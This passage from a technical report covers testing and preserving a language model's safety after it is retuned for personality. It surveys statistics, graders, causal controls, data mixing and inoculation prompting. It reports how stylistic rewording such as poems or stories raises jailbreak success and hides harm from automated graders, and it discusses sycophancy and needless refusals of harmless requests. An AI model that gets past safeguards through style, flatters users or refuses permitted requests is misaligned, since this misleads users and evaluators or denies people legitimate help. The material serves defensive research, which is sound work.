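
The same formula shows why a saturated benchmark, where models already score nearly full marks, can miss a change. Suppose retuning doubles the odds of an unsafe answer to every prompt. On easy prompts, the unsafe rate might rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, and detecting that would take about 23,500 prompts. On hard prompts, it might rise from 20% to 33%, and detecting that would take only about 170.

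OpenAI switched to harder tests for this reason, but building them from its existing models' failures can make a new model look safer than it is. Some of those failures happened by chance, so a new model will tend to do better on the same prompts even if it is no safer overall. In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that it expects earlier models to score low on its fixed jailbreak test because the prompts were designed to defeat such models. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which tests whether the new defences work against unfamiliar attacks.

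### What pairing gains

Both versions answer the same prompts, so a tester can compare them prompt by prompt. Here is an invented result for 1,200 prompts.

| | New version safe | New version unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Old version safe | 1,158 | 18 |
| Old version unsafe | 6 | 18 |

The old version gave 24 unsafe answers (2%) and the new one 36 (3%). *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for testing business software agents, recommends McNemar's test for pass-or-fail results like these. The test uses only the prompts on which the two versions disagree. Both versions failed on 18 prompts, the new version alone failed on another 18, and the old version alone failed on 6. If the versions were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur only about 2% of the time. A tester who compared only the totals could easily put the one-point rise down to chance, because its standard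 error is 0.64 points.

With pairing, the standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

where b and c count the prompts on which only the new or only the old version failed. Here it is 0.41 points. The more the two versions' failures overlap, the more pairing helps. If three-quarters of the old version's failures were also failures for the new one, about 580 prompts would be enough to detect the rise from 2% to 4%, instead of 1,140.

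A retuned model is probably vulnerable to many of the same jailbreaks as the original. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave small base models the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples. The rates at which two models failed to refuse each jailbreak had a correlation of 0.984 when they were made from the same base model, and 0.811 when their base models were trained separately on the same data. Personality training changes more than the order of examples, so the overlap after retuning may be smaller. Developers who also change the base model need to search for attacks again, because the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates against one model was also the most effective against the other in only 27% of pairs with separately trained base models.

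### Setting the limit

Many developers would release a model if the tests found no significant loss of safety. The trouble with this rule is that a small or noisy test rarely finds a significant loss, so the worse the test, the easier it is to pass. A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof:

release only if measured loss + 1.645 × standard error ≤ largest acceptable loss

Zhang and colleagues compare the two rules for a retuned model whose true score is 0.20 lower than the old model's, when the largest acceptable drop is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. Developers would release this model 56% of the time if they only checked for significant harm, but less than 0.1% of the time if they required it to pass the non-inferiority test.

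In the 1,200-prompt example, the left side is 1.0 + 1.645 × 0.41, or 1.7 points, so the new version passes if the limit is 2 points but fails if it is 1.5. A developer who chose the limit after seeing the result could justify either decision. The developer also needs to consider the limit in absolute numbers, since an increase of 2 points would mean 20,000 more unsafe answers per million similar requests.

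The stricter rule requires more test data. Showing that the loss is below one percentage point takes about 2,420 prompts per version, even when both versions fail 2% of the time. With the same prompts for both versions, about 620 are enough if the results differ on 1% of them. When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on a small image-recognition task, it kept the old model every time because they had too little data to certify a new one.

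Adding categories makes testing harder. If a developer tests 11 categories for any significant change at the 5% level, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 43%. The non-inferiority rule requires every category to pass, so adding categories doesn't make a bad model more likely to get through, but it makes a good one more likely to fail by chance. A good model with an 80% chance of passing each of 11 independent tests has only a 9% chance of passing them all.

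Averaging the categories would avoid that problem but could hide a real loss. In Kaplan's preliminary test of seven kinds of behaviour, two clearly worsened but the overall score did not change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) likewise describes fine-tuned models with the same overall misalignment rate but very different faults.

Developers also usually have several candidate models. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, all 100 candidates were slightly worse than the limit allowed. Releasing any candidate that passed let a bad model through 97.5% of the time, and correcting for the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. It is simpler to choose one candidate using a separate set of prompts, then run the final test once. If the model fails and the developer retrains it, the next test needs new prompts.

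### Randomness in answers and in training

Chat models choose their words partly at random, so they may refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on another. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four open models 876 harmful prompts 20 times each, with different settings and random choices. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got more than one kind of response (refusal, partial help or full help). Responses varied by far the most for copyright requests and hardly at all for requests about self-harm.

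Many of these changes cancel out in an average. They matter more when an engineer reads a list of prompts that the new version failed and the old one passed, since some of those failures would disappear on a second try. Running each prompt several times reduces the variance of the score. In an example by Miller, two answers per prompt reduce it by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of prompts. Miller advises against lowering the model's randomness setting to get steadier scores, because users will not be using the model at that setting.

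An average score may be too lenient for rules that a model must never break. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* counts a safety case as passed only if the model succeeds in every trial, out of three to five. A model that behaves safely 95% of the time would pass all five trials only 77% of the time. The method also turns each failure found in real use into a permanent test case.

Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines these choices, and two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce models with different safety scores.

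Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless data with five seeds each. The models became substantially more harmful in every case, but the amount varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model carried out 73% of unsafe instructions with one seed and 82% with another. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for several versions of Qwen3-8B and found smaller gaps. The rate of unsafe answers differed by at most 2.3 percentage points, though the rate of needless refusals differed by up to 8.0.

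Chang and colleagues estimated that the post-training seed explained about 19% of the variation in jailbreak success rates across their 150 models, with the data and the base model explaining the rest. Emergent misalignment can appear with one seed and not with another. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently across seeds in only 2 of 12 open models.

Small test sets make this worse. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports harm scores of 24 and 32 before an attack for two runs with identical settings. It used ten prompts, and with that few, a measured refusal rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 24% to 76%.

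Testing whether warmth training in general weakens safety requires training several models with it and several without it, using different random seeds, because a difference between one run of each may come from the seeds. A developer deciding whether to release one particular model can ignore the seed and test that model thoroughly.

### Graders and changes of style

Keyword graders like the one Cheung and Yang used need little computing power and always grade the same answer the same way, but they make more mistakes than trained models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that, on answers to XSTest's 450 prompts, phrase matching gave the same label as people 90.0% of the time, while WildGuard, a model trained to recognise refusals, did so 96.3% of the time. These figures exclude answers that people labelled differently from one another.

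Model graders can also make serious mistakes. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of cultural knowledge, combined phrase matching with a small model grader to identify refusals. People read 500 of the responses labelled as refusals and found that 27.2% contained a real answer.

The most important question when testing a model retuned for personality is whether style alone can change its safety grade. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested automated graders on answers that a language model had rewritten as bullet points, news or stories. People who graded the rewritten answers almost always agreed with the original labels, so the rewriting had not changed how harmful the answers were. But the share of unsafe answers that one popular grader missed rose from 12% to 36% for stories. Another grader's rate rose from 50% to 70%, and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. The test used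 only 100 answers, half of them unsafe, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a model retuned to tell stories in character could look safer just because the grader misses harm in that style.

Kaplan argues that a grader's faults cancel out in a before-and-after comparison if they affect both versions equally. Personality training makes that assumption doubtful because it can change the length and format of answers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry group that develops standard tests, warns that comparing systems removes the errors they share but not those that vary with length and format.

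A formula in *Noisy but Valid* (2026) can show how much this matters:

measured unsafe rate = f + (s − f) × true unsafe rate

Suppose a grader catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. If retuning raises the true rate of unsafe answers from 2% to 4%, the measured rate rises from 3.8% to 5.5%. But if the grader catches only 70% of the retuned model's unsafe answers because of its new style, the measured rate rises only to 4.7%, and the test misses about half of the true increase.

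To correct for this, people have to grade some of the answers too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses answers labelled by both people and the grader to estimate the grader's error rates, then adjusts the score. After personality training, each version of the model needs its own sample of answers graded by people, who should not know which version wrote which answer. The sample should include answers the grader marked as safe, since any harm it missed would be among them.

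Human checks matter most for jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several automated graders with 6,642 human labels and found that the graders' accuracy often fell close to chance. Another grader had already flagged all the labelled answers as harmful, so they were harder to judge than a typical sample.

Running the same grader twice does not reveal these problems. Kaplan's grader gave the same label 98.5% of the time on a second run, but it could have made the same mistakes both times. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, also counted the variation from choosing a different grader or rewording its instructions. Standard errors that ignored this variation were 53% to 70% too small.

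### Finding out whether personality is to blame

The tests so far can show that a retuned model is less safe, but not that its personality is the reason. To find out whether it is, a developer has to train comparison models from the same starting point.

The most important test is a same-data control, a second model fine-tuned on the same questions but without the new personality. Kaplan's experiment used this kind of control to study harmful medical advice rather than personality. The original Qwen model refused 87.1% of harmful requests, the version trained on harmful advice refused 62.3%, and a version trained on correct answers to the same questions refused 78.6%. If those figures are accurate, about 9 of the 25 points lost came from fine-tuning itself and 16 from the harmful advice. But Kaplan used only 35 harmful requests, so chance could explain the 9-point loss.

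For a warm model, the equivalent control is a model trained on the same conversations with ordinary replies, like Shi and colleagues' no-tone version. A second control trained on replies in the opposite style, like Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models, helps to separate the effect of warmth from the effect of any strong style. Ideally, the same model writes the warm, ordinary and cold replies, so that they differ only in tone.

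| Which models become less safe? | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Warm, cold and ordinary, by similar amounts | Fine-tuning or the conversations |
| Warm and cold, but not ordinary | A strong change of style |
| Warm only | Warmth |

A developer could get further evidence by training versions of the model with a quarter, half or all of the replies rewritten warmly, while keeping the questions and the amount of training fixed. If warmth weakens safety, the loss of safety should generally grow with the share of warm replies. Kaplan ran this kind of test with harmful advice. With reasoning off, the share of safe answers to the questions about resources fell by 5 points when a quarter of the advice was harmful, 15 points at half, 30 at three-quarters and 43 when all of it was. With reasoning on, the model showed no clear change until 90% of the advice was harmful, so warmth could still have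 an effect even if the loss does not grow steadily.

Fraser and colleagues used another control that is useful when all the fine-tuned models get worse. They trained a Llama model on its own answers to the questions in the training data. It was much less harmful than models trained on human-written answers to the same questions, which suggests that most of the damage came from the unfamiliar answers rather than from fine-tuning itself.

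A developer needs to train each of these models with several random seeds. Three styles, with the warm one trained at three strengths, make five versions, so using three seeds for each means training 15 models. That is affordable with LoRA on a small model, but much less so for a large commercial model.

### What developers do in practice

In May 2025, after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI described four kinds of checks it ran before a release: fixed tests, safety tests, conversations between the model and in-house experts, and small A/B tests with users. The experts, experienced model designers, looked for problems that scores might miss. At the time, OpenAI tested for deception and made-up facts mostly to track progress, not to block a release.

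In late 2025, OpenAI added mental health and emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model, and in March 2026 it added dynamic conversations. It also asks outside clinicians and safety experts to review its definitions and policies on these subjects, as it explains in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*.

By September 2026, the GPT-6 Astra card reported needless refusals alongside safety results and gave 95% confidence intervals for fixed jailbreak tests. OpenAI also retested the model against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. In its multi-turn jailbreak test, an attacking model adjusts its approach after each reply, and Astra passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt. Under that rule, a model that gives unsafe help in 1% of independent attempts would have about a 40% chance of failing a 50-attempt test.

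Live tests as small as those for GPT-5.1 Instant are imprecise, so OpenAI keeps measuring after release, when many more people use the model. These later measurements are more precise, but users have already received any bad replies by then.

OpenAI's promise to let personality and other behaviour block a release is harder to verify. OpenAI says Astra had to pass new alignment tests before staff could use it widely as a coding agent, but those tests check whether the model respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised task, not whether it flatters people. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, yet the system cards for GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant contain no sycophancy score. OpenAI also released GPT-5.3 Instant while acknowledging regressions on sexual content and self-harm, and the system card gives no limit on how large a regression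 would be acceptable.

There is some evidence that OpenAI's safety overseers can delay a release. Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, according to *Sept 2026 update* (2026), a report by the campaign group Not For Private Gain. This does not show that either request was about a model's personality.

### Who must retest a customised model

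When one company fine-tunes another's model, the original developer's safety scores no longer describe the product, but EU law rarely makes the second company responsible for retesting it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's obligations under the AI Act only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, its obligations cover only the modification. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the threshold is an indicator of a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

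The amount of compute used to retune a model is a poor guide to whether it needs retesting. Personality training uses far less than a third of the compute used in the original training. If a developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens and another company fine-tuned it on 10 million, the fine-tuning would use about a millionth of the original compute, because compute grows roughly in line with the number of tokens. Yet in the 2023 experiments, fine-tuning on as few as ten examples removed most of a model's refusals.

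The threshold does not apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a model fine-tuned by its own developer counts as the same model at a later stage of its life, and the developer's existing obligations continue.

Separate rules depend on a product's purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a company that turns a general chatbot into a high-risk system, for example by adapting it to screen job applicants, may become the provider of that system. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and the first of them now apply from December 2027, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). These rules would usually not cover a friendlier customer service bot.

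In most cases, it is up to the company that customises a model to run a regression test against the original model. The company also needs to test again when its supplier changes the original. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which updating a base model and the adapters that companies had trained for it made some individual answers worse, even though the update was meant to be an improvement.

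## Choosing training data that keeps safety

A developer whose retuned model fails a regression test can change the training data and retrain. The main options are to add safety examples, remove damaging examples, rewrite the conversations, or change the prompts that go with them.

### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest method is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data. Bianchi and colleagues published an early set of such pairs, SafeInstr, in 2023. According to the summary in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, models often responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts when refusals made up about 5% of the training data.

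The choice of safety examples also affects how harmful the fine-tuned model is. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), a model fine-tuned without safety data had a harmfulness score of 2.37. Adding 150 random safety examples lowered the score to 1.48, while 150 explicit refusals spread across different kinds of harm lowered it to 1.19.

Adding more safety examples doesn't always make a model safer. *DataRx* (2026) describes models trained on maths problems mixed with safety examples from one of two public collections, Aegis or BeaverTails. A few examples from Aegis sharply reduced the number of successful attacks, but a larger share sometimes increased it again. A larger share of BeaverTails examples made the models less safe, possibly because many of the collection's supposedly safe answers are of low quality.

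Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model whose developers increased the number of harmful requests used to create refusal examples from 50 to 465, without adding general data. The general data's share of the mix fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring that share fixed most of the problem, but the model still refused some requests about helping a friend in crisis until the developers gave more weight to good examples of such help. That mistake would be especially serious in a companion app. The tests at this stage used only 34 harmless requests, so the size of the change is uncertain.

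A more targeted remedy is to add harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, paired with helpful answers, to the training data. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on harmful prompts refused 74% to 84% of these look-alikes. With one look-alike added for every harmful prompt, it refused 30% to 51%. The attack success rate on one jailbreak benchmark rose by 3.0 or 4.8 percentage points, depending on how the researchers chose the harmful prompts, but stayed well below its level before safety training. Equal numbers also gave the best balance among the mixtures compared in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), with 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 examples against over-refusal.

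### Refusals in the new voice

If every playful training example is helpful and every refusal is in a standard assistant voice, a model could learn never to refuse in its playful voice. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *When Style Breaks Safety*. They trained models on 10,000 harmless requests in a single style, such as "Write a poem to ...", and measured how often the models answered harmful requests in the same style. The table shows the change in attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percentage points.

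| Style | No safety examples | Ordinary safety examples | 50 safety examples in the same style |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Computer code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Fifty safety examples in the matching style, only 0.5% of the data, kept the attack success rate below its original level for every style in all three models tested. Ordinary safety examples were enough for lists and code but not for poems. The matching examples only slightly reduced the quality of the styled answers.

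In these experiments, the user asks for the style. A playful assistant jokes without being asked, so the results support in-character refusals only indirectly.

Pang and colleagues wrote refusals in character. When a user asked how to force employees to sign illegal contracts, the plain refusal cited labour law and the duties of a responsible AI assistant, while the kind character's refusal appealed to professional ethics and respect for human dignity. But their comparison data paired plain refusals with ordinary conversations, so the refusals matched the surrounding style in both datasets. To find out whether a character needs its own refusals, someone would have to train a model on in-character conversations with plain refusals.

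The wording of refusals in the safety data also affects how often a model refuses needlessly. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares safety examples that only refuse, only give reasons, or do both. Models trained on reasons alone had the lowest rate of needless refusals, whether they saw 256 examples or 2,048. This approach suits a character, who can explain in its own voice why it won't help instead of using a stock phrase. Phrases such as "as an AI" may help a model keep refusing harmful requests, but Li and colleagues advise using them sparingly because they make answers wordy.

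### Filtering out damaging examples

Some harmless examples weaken refusals far more than others, so a developer can try to remove the worst ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues turned their danger and safety directions into a score for each training example z:

risk(z) = Σₘ ⟨ ΔWₘ(z) ÷ ‖ΔWₘ(z)‖ , D̂ₘ − Ŝₘ ⟩

ΔWₘ(z) is the change that one training step on z would make to weight matrix m, and D̂ₘ and Ŝₘ are the danger and safety directions for that matrix, scaled to length one. The sum covers all the matrices that LoRA adjusts. If a matrix's update has a cosine of 0.10 with the danger direction and 0.02 with the safety direction, that matrix adds 0.08 to the score. Dividing by the length of the update prevents short answers from scoring high just because they are short.

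To test the score, the researchers ranked the examples in Dolly and trained separate models on 1,000 examples from each of five risk levels. The table compares the attack success rates after training with those for a simpler filter that rates each example with an existing safety reward model.

| Model and filter | Riskiest | 2 | 3 | 4 | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, risk score | 71.27% | 29.45% | 10.18% | 7.27% | 2.55% |
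| Llama-3.1-8B, risk score | 79.82% | 57.27% | 37.45% | 5.27% | 4.73% |
| Llama-2-7B, risk score | 45.27% | 14.73% | 5.45% | 2.55% | 0.36% |
| Qwen3-8B, reward model | 59.82% | 14.91% | 4.55% | 13.82% | 5.45% |

The risk score put all five groups in the right order in 10 of the 12 settings tested. The reward model did so in only one of six, but the average gap between its riskiest and safest groups was 43.8 points, nearly as large as the risk score's 49.9. A developer who only wants to discard the worst examples may therefore do almost as well with the reward model, which is the simpler filter.

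The risk score needs much more preparation. The developer has to train the two reference models that define the directions, then compute a gradient for every example, which requires access to the model's weights. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model also worked for the 32-billion-parameter version, which reduces the computation needed. The scores transferred less well between model families. When Llama was trained on the examples that Qwen's scores ranked safest, its attack success rate was still 28.00%.

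Reward models are an imperfect way to choose training data that keeps a model safe. Li and colleagues used five of them to pick the best and worst 4,000 examples from a medical dataset. The best examples always produced a safer model, but the reward models' selections often differed. Most of the reward models also scored a reformatted version of the data lower than the original, even though the reformatted version protected safety better.

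*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes another approach, in which a selector learns from a small set of clinician-approved answers and keeps the candidate examples it ranks highest. This avoids labelling each example as risky. A shop or games company would first have to assemble its own trusted set.

Nobody has tested Wang, Zhang and colleagues' score on personality data, where filtering could remove the personality. For instance, the answers that Zhao and colleagues flagged for Gaston were more exaggerated than his other answers.

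### Rewriting the conversations

Instead of removing examples, a developer can rewrite them, and even changing their format can help preserve safety. Li and colleagues had a safety-trained Llama model rewrite the answers in three datasets as itemised text, then trained three models on the original and rewritten versions separately. Training on the rewritten answers led to lower attack success rates in 17 of 18 comparisons. For example, Llama-3's rate on plain harmful questions was 15.34% after training on the original medical answers and 4.50% after training on the rewritten ones.

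This seems to conflict with He and colleagues' finding that many damaging examples are lists. The difference may be due to who wrote the answers. A safety-trained model wrote Li and colleagues' new versions, so they probably resembled what such models already write. Familiar answers also did less damage in Fraser and colleagues' experiment.

Cheung and Yang first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ten sets of dialogues, one for the high and one for the low end of each of the "Big Five" personality traits. The set with disagreeable users produced the safest model. They then had GPT-4o rewrite both sides of their ChatGPT conversations so that the users were blunt and sceptical, and the replies stayed warm and calmed the exchange. The idea is to train the model on warm replies to users who push back as well as to users who agree.

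The table compares this full method with the versions that changed only the replies or only the users. Each cell gives the attack success rate on harmful requests, followed by the change in warmth score relative to the untrained model.

| Model | Warm replies only | Blunt users only | Blunt users and calming replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.33% (+0.030) | 22.33% (+0.004) | 27.67% (+0.017) |
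| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.00% (+0.012) | 35.67% (−0.008) | 41.33% (+0.022) |
| Mistral-7B | 36.00% (+0.028) | 32.33% (−0.004) | 26.67% (+0.013) |
| SmolLM3-3B | 51.67% (+0.008) | 18.00% (+0.009) | 42.33% (+0.009) |

The full method led to a lower attack success rate than training on warm replies alone in every model. Training on blunt users alone lowered the rate further in three of the four models, but it lost most of the warmth except in SmolLM3, which became just as warm as with the full method and far safer. The full method also left SmolLM3 and Qwen with attack success rates slightly above their pre-training rates of 38.00% and 40.33%.

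Cheung and Yang compared the full method with warm replies alone on two safety tests for each of four models. Because they tested four models, they used a strict threshold of p < 0.0125. Three of the eight differences met this threshold, compared with five of eight in their experiment with mental health conversations. In that second experiment, Qwen's attack success rate was 66.00%, still 15 points higher than before training.

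It is also unclear why the full method was safer than warm replies alone. GPT-4o wrote the calming replies from a prompt that included instructions to refuse harmful requests when necessary and to avoid sycophantic agreement. The prompt for the ordinary warm replies had neither instruction, and this difference alone might explain the improvement. The experiment lacked a version with both the original users and the original replies, so the low rates for blunt users may come mostly from ChatGPT's cautious answers.

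The method also had drawbacks. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test fell by 3.87 points for Llama, 2.43 for Mistral, 2.07 for SmolLM3 and 1.49 for Qwen. Some apparent refusals were evasions. When asked how to torture someone, the model replied that it wasn't sure what the user meant and offered to help once they explained. In a five-turn conversation about a security tool, it gave nearly the same general description every time, even in reply to a harmless question about the tool's features. This example suggests that over-refusal could be a problem, but Cheung and Yang did not measure it.

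### Matching tone to the task

A developer may not need the new personality everywhere. The table shows how Shi and colleagues assigned tones by subject in their smaller dataset.

| Tone | Subjects | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Mainly maths, logic and law | 39.6% |
| Professional | Medicine and safety | 29.1% |
| Warm | Emotional support | 16.7% |
| Firm | Users pressing for agreement | 14.6% |

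Training on this adaptive version made the models more honest than always-warm training did, but comparisons with the original models gave mixed results.

| Test (original → adaptive) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 81% → 89% | 93% → 85% | 90% → 87% |
| Answers that did not side with the user | 3.7% → 9.6% | 6.4% → 7.9% | 4.3% → 5.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 74% → 71% | 82% → 78% | 73% → 73% |
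| MedQA | 59% → 55% | 66% → 64% | 68% → 64% |
| Writing code | 43% → 32% | 76% → 73% | 63% → 64% |
| Empathy in counselling (out of 5) | 3.47 → 3.57 | 3.95 → 3.69 | 3.55 → 3.58 |

The safety test has 700 requests, so Llama's gain and Qwen's loss are both too large to attribute to the choice of questions. The same data therefore made Llama safer and Qwen less safe. Sycophancy fell in all three models but remained extremely common.

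Shi and colleagues' larger set of ChatGPT conversations allows a fairer test because it includes a version with the original replies. The three models trained on the adaptive version gave safe answers 87%, 87% and 92% of the time, compared with 84%, 87% and 89% for those trained on the original replies, so varying the tone did not reduce safety there. However, all three adaptive models scored lower for empathy than before training, while the always-warm models scored higher.

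Assigning a tone to each source dataset is also crude. For example, a user frightened about a medical result needs a reply that is both accurate and kind. Shi and colleagues suggest choosing the tone for each message instead, but they did not try this.

### Training a safety-minded character

Pang and colleagues' safe-role training tries to make a model safer by giving it a careful, kind character. Its 609 questions came from two personality questionnaires and a survey of social values, because people with different characters answer such questions differently. A language model also turned the questions into everyday situations, so that the trained model would learn more than how to fill in questionnaires. For example, "I make friends easily" became a story about meeting neighbours after moving house. Refusals were only a small part of the data.

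Safe-role training worked best on base models. Llama-3.1-8B's average attack success rate was 8.69% after safe-role training and 15.31% after training on ordinary conversations with plain refusals. When the researchers forced each answer to begin with agreement, the rates rose to 16.54% and 42.64%, respectively. But developers who retune a personality usually start from a chat model. The two chat models in the study resisted standard attacks better after the ordinary training.

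Safe-role training reduced over-refusal in the chat models. Qwen3-4B fully answered 66.4% of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests, compared with 56.8% after ordinary training, and Qwen2.5-3B answered 42.8%, compared with 26.4%. Without the everyday situations, Qwen3-4B answered only 44.0%. Even the best of these models completely refused 27.2% of the harmless requests, which would annoy customers.

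A developer can also describe the character in a system prompt instead of training the model on it. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the prompt lowered the average attack success rate from 37.19% to 33.03%, while training lowered it to 18.83%.

### Changing the prompt during training

The prompts in the training data can limit what a model learns from the answers. Lyu and colleagues' "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing" (2024) proposes leaving the safety prompt out during fine-tuning and adding it only when people use the model. This is meant to tie the model's new behavior to the prompts it saw in training, so that with the unfamiliar safety prompt it still responds as cautiously as it did before fine-tuning.

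Xiao and colleagues tested a safety prompt, added at the time of use, on models trained on Dolly, and the results depended heavily on the model. Without any protection, the attack success rate rose by 41.6 points in Llama, 33.8 in Gemma and 29.5 in Qwen. With the prompt, it rose by 11.2 points in Llama, fell by 1.4 in Gemma and rose by 37.6 in Qwen. The prompt can also weaken the new style. Gemma's score for answers in Shakespearean English ended 8.2 points below the untrained model's with the prompt, but 2.2 points above it without.

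In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "Flatter the user", to the training examples and removes it after training. The model should then learn to flatter only when told to. Suppose a model gives a flattering opening a probability of 5% normally and 60% when told to flatter. The opening adds 3.0 to the training loss without the instruction and 0.5 with it, so the instruction leaves the model with much less to learn.

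This works only if the instruction draws out the unwanted behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions often failed to draw out harmful advice, perhaps because the model refused them. Telling the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) addresses two other weaknesses of inoculation. The unwanted behaviour can still appear under unrelated prompts, and the model may learn less of the wanted behaviour. The paper's remedy is to add clean examples, which show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. These are 5% of the data but are repeated often enough to make up 25% of the training. Their prompts are varied and don't ask for the unwanted behaviour. All the other examples keep the inoculation instruction.

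They tried this in six setups, one of which used sycophantic answers to teach a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to introduce itself. Compared with ordinary inoculation, their method reduced the unwanted behaviour under unrelated prompts in every setup and kept more of the wanted behaviour on average. Treating a flawed example as clean did much more damage than the opposite mistake, so it is better to treat an example as clean only when that is certain.

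The trained model still shows the unwanted behaviour when a user asks for it. Inoculation also requires a visible fault in the training data that developers can describe in the instruction. If harmless playful data weakens refusals because the update to the weights is too large, the data contains no such fault to describe.

### A playful shop assistant

Suppose an online hardware shop has a polite assistant and wants a playful one. The shop has 10,000 playful conversations about paint, tools and cleaning products. Customers sometimes ask dangerous questions, such as how to make a poisonous gas from household cleaners. They also ask safe ones that sound similar, such as which cleaners they should never mix.

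| Method | What the shop would do | What it needs | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety examples | Add 500 playful refusals and 500 playful answers to similar harmless questions | About 1,000 good examples | The assistant refuses ordinary questions about bleach or knives |
| Filtering | Score all the conversations and drop the riskiest fifth | Two reference models and access to the weights, or a safety reward model | The funniest replies disappear |
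| Blunt customers | Rewrite customers as rude and replies as good-humoured | A language model to rewrite every conversation | Evasive answers and some lost knowledge |
| Tone by task | Joke about paint colours, but not about injuries or poisoning | A label for each conversation | Messages that mix the two |
| Safe character | Design a joker who cares about customers' safety | New questions and everyday situations | More needless refusals |
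| Safety prompt at use | Train without a safety prompt and add one on the website | Almost nothing | Less humour, and little protection in some models |
| Inoculation | Ask for flattery in training wherever the jokes flatter customers | A few hundred clean examples | Customers can still request flattery |

The shop should start with the safety examples, because they have the best evidence and cost little. In a refusal, the assistant could give the reason and stay in character, for example, "I'll help you clean anything in this house, but that recipe could kill everyone in it." The harmless half of the set should include the question about which cleaners not to mix, because a shop assistant that refuses to answer it makes customers less safe.

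Next, the shop could have its existing assistant write the playful replies, so that they stay close to its usual answers. Labelling conversations by tone is also worthwhile, since a joke would be a poor reply to someone who has just breathed in fumes. Filtering makes sense only if refusals still fall after these changes. Inoculation would help if the jokes often flatter customers, but not if the only problem is that the assistant refuses less often.

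The shop should also test harmful requests written in a cheerful tone, because a playful assistant encourages customers to write playfully. When Shi and colleagues added happy remarks to risky questions, Llama's share of safe answers fell by 6.5 percentage points, even before any change to its personality.

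## Limiting or repairing the change to the model

A developer can also keep the training data as it is and either limit how much training changes the model or undo part of the change afterwards. Another option is to set the model's personality with a prompt instead of retraining it.

### How SaRFT works

Zhao and colleagues designed Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning (SaRFT) for characters whose lines weaken a model's refusals. The method picks out risky training answers, then limits what the model learns from them.

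To pick them out, it runs the original model in three ways: with no system prompt (ref), with a description of the character (role), and with the description plus unsafe instructions (unsafe). Each training answer y to a question x gets two scores:

role score = log [ p_role(y | x) ÷ p_ref(y | x) ]

unsafe score = log [ p_unsafe(y | x) ÷ p_ref(y | x) ]

An answer counts as risky if its unsafe score is higher than its role score. Suppose one of Gaston's boasts has a log-probability of −60 with no prompt, −48 with his description and −45 with the unsafe instructions added. Its role score is 12 and its unsafe score is 15, so it is risky. Both scores subtract the same no-prompt log-probability, which cancels out when they are compared, so an answer is risky whenever adding the unsafe instructions makes it more likely.

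The model then trains on all the answers, including the risky ones, with this loss:

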